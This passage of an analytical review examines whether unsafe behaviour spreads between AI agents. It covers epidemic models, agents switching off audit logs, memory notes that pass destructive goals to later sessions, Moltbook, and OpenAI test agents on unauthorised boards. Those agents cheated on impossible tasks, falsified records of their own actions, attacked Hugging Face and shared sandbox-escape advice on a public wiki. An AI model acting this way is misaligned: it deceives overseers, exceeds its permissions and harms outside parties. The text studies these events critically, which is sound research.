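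The samples are also small. Harm in 8 of 20 scenarios is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%, which puts the threshold between 1.6 and 5.2 handovers. The 20 normal tasks produced no harm, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%, so these tests cannot show that seeds are rare.

### What the epidemic model adds

A simpler explanation for the benchmark results is that language models follow their context. An agent that finds a nearly finished action in its history tends to finish it. This explains the high harm rates and the influence of complete tool calls without any epidemiology. The epidemic model takes the chance of adoption as an input, so these results cannot confirm what it implies about groups. However, the model does make several predictions that don't follow from the simpler explanation.

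One prediction of the epidemic model is a threshold at R0 = 1. At 40% adoption, cutting handovers from four to two lowers R0 from 1.6 to 0.8, so outbreaks that could have reached much of a large population should stop happening. Context-following alone implies only that each infected session will expose half as many recipients.

Preventing seeds and preventing spread should also have different effects. Halving the number of seeds should lead to about half as many outbreaks, but those that start should grow as large as before. Cutting the time a session stays infected should reduce R0 as much as cutting the rate of handovers by the same percentage. The two-model example also implies that changing which models hand work to which can start or stop an outbreak, even if no model's susceptibility changes.

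Finally, if unsafe behaviour spreads between sessions, cases should follow the paths of contact. If session A affects B and B affects C, blocking the link from B to C should protect C. Blocking it should not protect C if the behaviour is caused by a task the sessions share.

The Tencent researchers tested none of these predictions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* offers some support for an epidemic description, since transmission slowed as clean assistants ran out. But testing the threshold would require varying the number of handovers while keeping the models and tasks the same.

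### Whether contacts act independently

In the simplest form of the model, each contact has an independent chance of success. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) provides evidence against this. Agents in a simulated software project wrote their own messages and were required to keep an audit log on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo then removed selected messages from the conversations and had the agents decide again.

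In 74% of the 485 violations suitable for analysis, another agent's message directly supported the decision. Removing the supporting messages reduced the violation rate from 98% to 9%. This is stronger evidence of influence than observational studies of friends can provide, because the agent and its instructions stayed the same while the messages changed. However, the violation rate was 40% when agents had incentives and 13% under neutral conditions, so the agents' surroundings were a common cause that explains part of the behaviour.

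In 61% of the 485 cases, any one of several messages would have been enough to produce the violation. When Chidichimo removed only the most important message in these cases, 93% of the decisions were still violations. Once one message has persuaded an agent, further messages add little, so a model that treats contacts as independent would overstate their combined effect. In another 5% of cases, the messages worked only together. A model with a fixed chance per contact cannot represent this, because one contact might have no effect until a second is added.

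Each message could also be harmless on its own. If agents that have broken no rule send ordinary reports, and another agent draws a bad conclusion from them, the senders have influenced the recipient. But this is not contagion in the strict sense, because the senders were never in the state that the recipient entered.

A similar doubt applies to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026). Its agents played repeated three-player games that set self-interest against the good of the group, and became more antisocial over time. But each betrayal changes how much the other players can expect to gain by cooperating. An agent that stops cooperating after a betrayal may be sensibly protecting itself, without having acquired a general tendency to behave badly.

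### Notes left for later sessions

An agent's working text normally disappears when its session ends. An agent with long-term memory can save notes that it reads in later sessions, so unsafe behaviour can continue after the session in which it began.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 blog post, argues that initially rare values could spread and become common. In its example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a secret note urging later sessions to improve AI welfare. Over many sessions, the concern might grow into a reason to take power from the developer. Tests before release could miss this because the AI would still be behaving well then, and testers could not easily reproduce the long history of notes that later changes it.

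The post also argues from selection. An AI whose values include a wish for long-term influence has a reason to pass those values on, so they should reach later sessions more often than others. This mechanism is clearer than those in many arguments about selfish AI, since the post specifies what varies, how it is inherited and why it affects copying. It still depends on later sessions accepting the notes, and on the notes surviving any editing or deletion of the memory. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

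Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested the first step with 11 models and 20 scenarios. They prompted one agent with a bad goal that it could not carry out in its own session. A second agent then started with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, and could read the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the first agent treated a folder of documents as dangerous but had no permission to delete it, so it left a note. The second agent had permission and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of the documents.

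When the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, sometimes hinting that later sessions would have to finish the job, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the first agent valued, without telling it to act or leave notes, the second agent did so in 18%. No transfer occurred when the researchers removed the goal from the first agent's prompt, so the notes influenced the second agent's behaviour, which its model and task alone do not explain.

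Testing Redwood Research's claim about selection requires a further comparison, between scenarios where the AI's goal concerns its own future, such as copying itself out of its developer's reach, and scenarios where it does not, such as softening a user's emails. If the claim is right, goals that concern the AI's own future should reach later sessions more often. The comparison would be imperfect, because in every scenario the first agent could not act, which gave it a reason to leave a note whatever its goal.

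Das and colleagues also found that goals could persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work. This resembles a contaminated well more than an infection spreading between people, because one note can affect every session that reads it even if none of them writes another. R0 would then be a poor guide to the danger. Deleting the original note would distinguish the two processes, since new cases would continue only if later sessions had left notes of their own.

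## AI agents on shared message boards

In experiments on contagion between agents, researchers choose which agent starts it and know what each agent saw. In 2026 they could also look for contagion that nobody had started deliberately. Tens of thousands of agents posted on Moltbook, a social network built for them, and agents at OpenAI set up message boards that the company had not authorised. In both places agents began to write or act alike, and it looked to outsiders as if something was spreading.

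### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion, issued manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

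Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and journalists found that people could post directly as any agent. Anyone studying whether agents influenced one another therefore first had to work out which posts came from agents acting on their own.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish agents posting autonomously from those prompted by people. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post will do so at irregular times. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as influenced by people. The rest were ambiguous.

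The method is ingenious but rough. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its score will be about √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts on one wake-up in five scores 0.89 and lands in the ambiguous group, even though no person is involved. Accounts in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but posting every four hours would produce only six posts, so many of them must have followed some other schedule. Some may have been simple scripts.

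Li had no posts of known origin to check the classification against, and relied instead on an outage in early February, after which every agent had to log in again. Li writes in one passage that irregular accounts returned first because people were there to log them in, but in another that regular accounts returned first because they needed no help. These claims contradict each other, so the outage does little to confirm the classification.

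The comments give stronger evidence of manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of one another on the same post. Regardless of who ran these accounts, the number of comments would be a poor measure of what agents were picking up from each other.

### The origin of Crustafarianism

The religion, Crustafarianism, was built around crustaceans and moulting. Li traced it to a 29 January post announcing that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The account posted at irregular intervals, and Li thinks the absurd humour points to a human author. The humour is weak evidence, since language models can also write absurd announcements.

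Li also notes that Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts before the outage to 0.18% afterwards, as expected if people had been keeping it going. But the phrase "my human" fell further, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to the site's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A fall after the outage therefore can't show that people were behind a theme. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of the same site, concludes that public traces can't establish how much of this activity came from human prompting. It still seems most likely that Crustafarianism started as a human joke.

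Most accounts that used the name "Crustafarianism" probably got it from somewhere, whether a post, an owner or the news, because models are unlikely to have invented the same name independently. The phrase "my human" reached all the agents through one set of instructions, so its use has a common cause. Talk of consciousness, which appeared in 10.2% of posts before the outage, may require neither copying nor shared instructions, since models often drift towards that subject when they talk among themselves. A graph of mentions per day would make all three look like spreading ideas.

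### Whether agents changed after contact

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested directly whether agents influence one another. Each time an agent commented on a post, the study compared up to 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment with up to 20 from after it, to see whether the later ones were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. As a control, it made the same comparison using random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. On average, agents' later posts were no closer to the posts they had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with the control. Votes made no difference either, as agents' next posts were no closer to their popular posts than to their unpopular ones.

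This is the best evidence against lasting contagion on Moltbook, but an average can hide rare events. If one agent in a thousand adopted a new belief after reading a post, the average would barely change. Agents also read many posts without commenting, and the test can't detect how those posts affected them. Li, Li and Zhou also didn't separate agents acting alone from agents directed by a person.

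*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, which the study calls emotional contagion. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem opposed. An agent that replies to a quarrel has the quarrel in its working text, and its answer will probably reflect that. Once the agent moves on, the quarrel is no longer in that text. This short-lived effect can be strong. In a simulated community in *Got a Secret?* (2026), one agent disclosed sensitive details in 27 of 29 messages after reading posts that made disclosure seem normal. The study concludes that a community's norms can influence agents that haven't internalised them.

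But a thread about a divisive subject could also be hostile throughout even if no reply affected the next. To check for this, researchers could give agents the same thread with and without its early hostile posts.

The forums' writing styles became more distinct over time. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 days of posts and studied 42 of the site's forums closely. The difference in vocabulary between forums grew by about a third. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight. But agents that stayed for a long time did not change how they wrote. Newcomers already resembled the forum in their first post, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

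A forum can therefore acquire its own style through who joins and who leaves, without any agent influencing another. Shalizi and Thomas warned that when similar people form ties, the result can look like contagion, and the same sorting seems to happen among agents here. The evidence about newcomers is less conclusive than it looks, though, because an agent can read a forum before posting there, so its first post may already be an imitation. That post will also be on the forum's topic, which alone makes it more similar to that forum's posts than to those of a random forum.

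On Moltbook, "contagion" fairly describes how the tone of a thread might affect the next reply. The term was misleading about the beliefs that made headlines, because it suggested that agents were converting one another and left out the owners who prompted them, the operators who flooded the site with comments, and the company whose instructions supplied one of the most common phrases.

### The boards at OpenAI

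In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice program by using one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

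Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the answers within hours, but they believed that an automated judge would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this judge worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such judge, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

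Other OpenAI agents had posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They shared test answers and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. Ars Technica reports that the activity lasted six weeks, while Fortune (2026) reports roughly two months and Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits. One agent can use several names, so the number of names doesn't show how many agents took part. OpenAI told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face.

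By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consisted of only a few posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### Transmission, a shared cause or repeated discovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, which proposed the epidemic model of agent sessions, lists several ways agents could have ended up on the same board. A hidden channel might have carried the board's location from one session to another, their tasks might have pointed them to it, they might have found it independently, or the location might already have been on the public web. Their convergence is compatible with all of these.

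In the Hugging Face case, the answer depends on which behaviour one wants to explain.

Agents seem to have independently come up with the idea of a shared message board more than once. Agents had been leaving one another messages in June, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared software repository they had used, which erased the messages. New runs began on 7 July. By the next afternoon some agents had a board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of it, started the one that became the main board. The erased messages could not have given these agents the idea, but they may have acquired the habit in training, which would be a common cause. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, and one said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

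Agents with impossible tasks searched the same shared repository for ways to cheat and found the messages there. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. If the number had kept multiplying at its initial rate, it would have passed 2,800 by then. More agents arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, so a graph of participants partly reflects the company's launch schedule.

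Agents on the board both invented customs independently and copied them from each other, sometimes with the same custom. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. The next morning an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and copied the arrangement, and its reasoning shows that it knew it was following a new convention. At least three agents also seem to have separately found ways to falsify the record of their own actions, but their methods did not catch on. After another agent published a reusable version, at least 30 agents had falsified records by the end of the day, and at least 96 eventually did. Since all these agents ran on nearly the same models, the difference suggests that the published files mattered.

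Joining the attack is the clearest case of transmission. The investigators looked at 533 agents that were on the board around the time of the attack. About 20% were taking part when one agent reported a breakthrough, and over 90% were within hours. Hundreds of agents would have been very unlikely to turn to the same company on the same morning without the report.

But the agents found the report persuasive because they already wanted the same thing. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about the scoring, 25 had a direct assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. One agent gave both kinds of reason when it overrode its own doubts: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

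### What the investigators could compare

Three kinds of data would help to separate transmission from a shared cause.

| Data | What the data could show | Hugging Face attack | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each agent read the board and when it changed course | Whether contact came before the change | Reconstructed from about 1,300 transcripts | Times of posts, but not of reading |
| Agents with the same tasks that never read the board | How often agents misbehave without contact | None in the transcripts | None |
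| Different models with the same tasks | Whether one model is responsible | Two models, one of which made up about 95% of the attackers | Only what agents called themselves |

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had accessed the board, so readers can't tell from them how many of the other agents tried to cheat, or attacked something else, without any encouragement. Logs of those other agents presumably exist, since they took the same test in the same week.

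GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. Nearly all the other attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Sol agents may have been harder to recruit, but they may also have had different tasks or started at different times.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on Sol to read most of the transcripts, which run to millions of words. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

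Researchers outside OpenAI had only the wiki's public history to work from. The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* dates the first successful post to 24 May and the start of mass coordination to 16 June. A slow spread from agent to agent could explain the three-week delay, but so could the launch of a large new batch of agents on 16 June. Only OpenAI's launch records could settle this. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested. One of them, Cormac Slade Byrd, later told Fortune (2026) that agents had tried a variety of venues and approaches, which fits repeated discovery better than news of a single site spreading among agents.

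### Recruits, organisers and the people in charge

The idea of contagion is useful in the Hugging Face case because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did within a morning. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this. The idea also points to a remedy, which is to cut the connections between agents that have no reason to communicate.

But agents on the board also organised one another's work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and when investigators traced 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Agents divided into teams, put holds on one another's work and recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Some volunteers hesitated, then gave in under pressure. Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked for permission to email a researcher outside OpenAI, another objected,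 and the first dropped the plan. An epidemic model that counts agents as infected or healthy can't represent any of this, so a sociologist who studies how groups organise might have been more useful than an epidemiologist.

The metaphor also makes the outbreak sound like something that happened to OpenAI. People there gave agents tasks that many of them could not complete, connected them to a shared service that did not keep users apart, and let some of them run for days. None of them intended an attack, and the developers of ExploitGym did not mean to set impossible tasks. Still, people could have made these decisions differently, and Hugging Face and the wiki's volunteer maintainers bore some of the consequences. When an agent warned the others on 19 June that a moderator was deleting their pages, OpenAI had not told the public what its agents were doing.

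Only 3 to 6 of the agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some saw no way to reach one. That is partly the agents' failing, since they did not look for a way, but it is also a result of the test's design, which would be easy to change.

OpenAI could measure how much communication between agents contributed to the attacks by running the same test four ways, with and without a board and with and without impossible tasks. If isolated agents with impossible tasks attack outside companies nearly as often as connected ones, the tasks are the main problem. If attacks happen only when agents can communicate, the board matters more. If attacks require both the board and impossible tasks, as seems likely from the transcripts, removing either would help. The experiment would need a sealed network and the internal model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI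 has since deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers.
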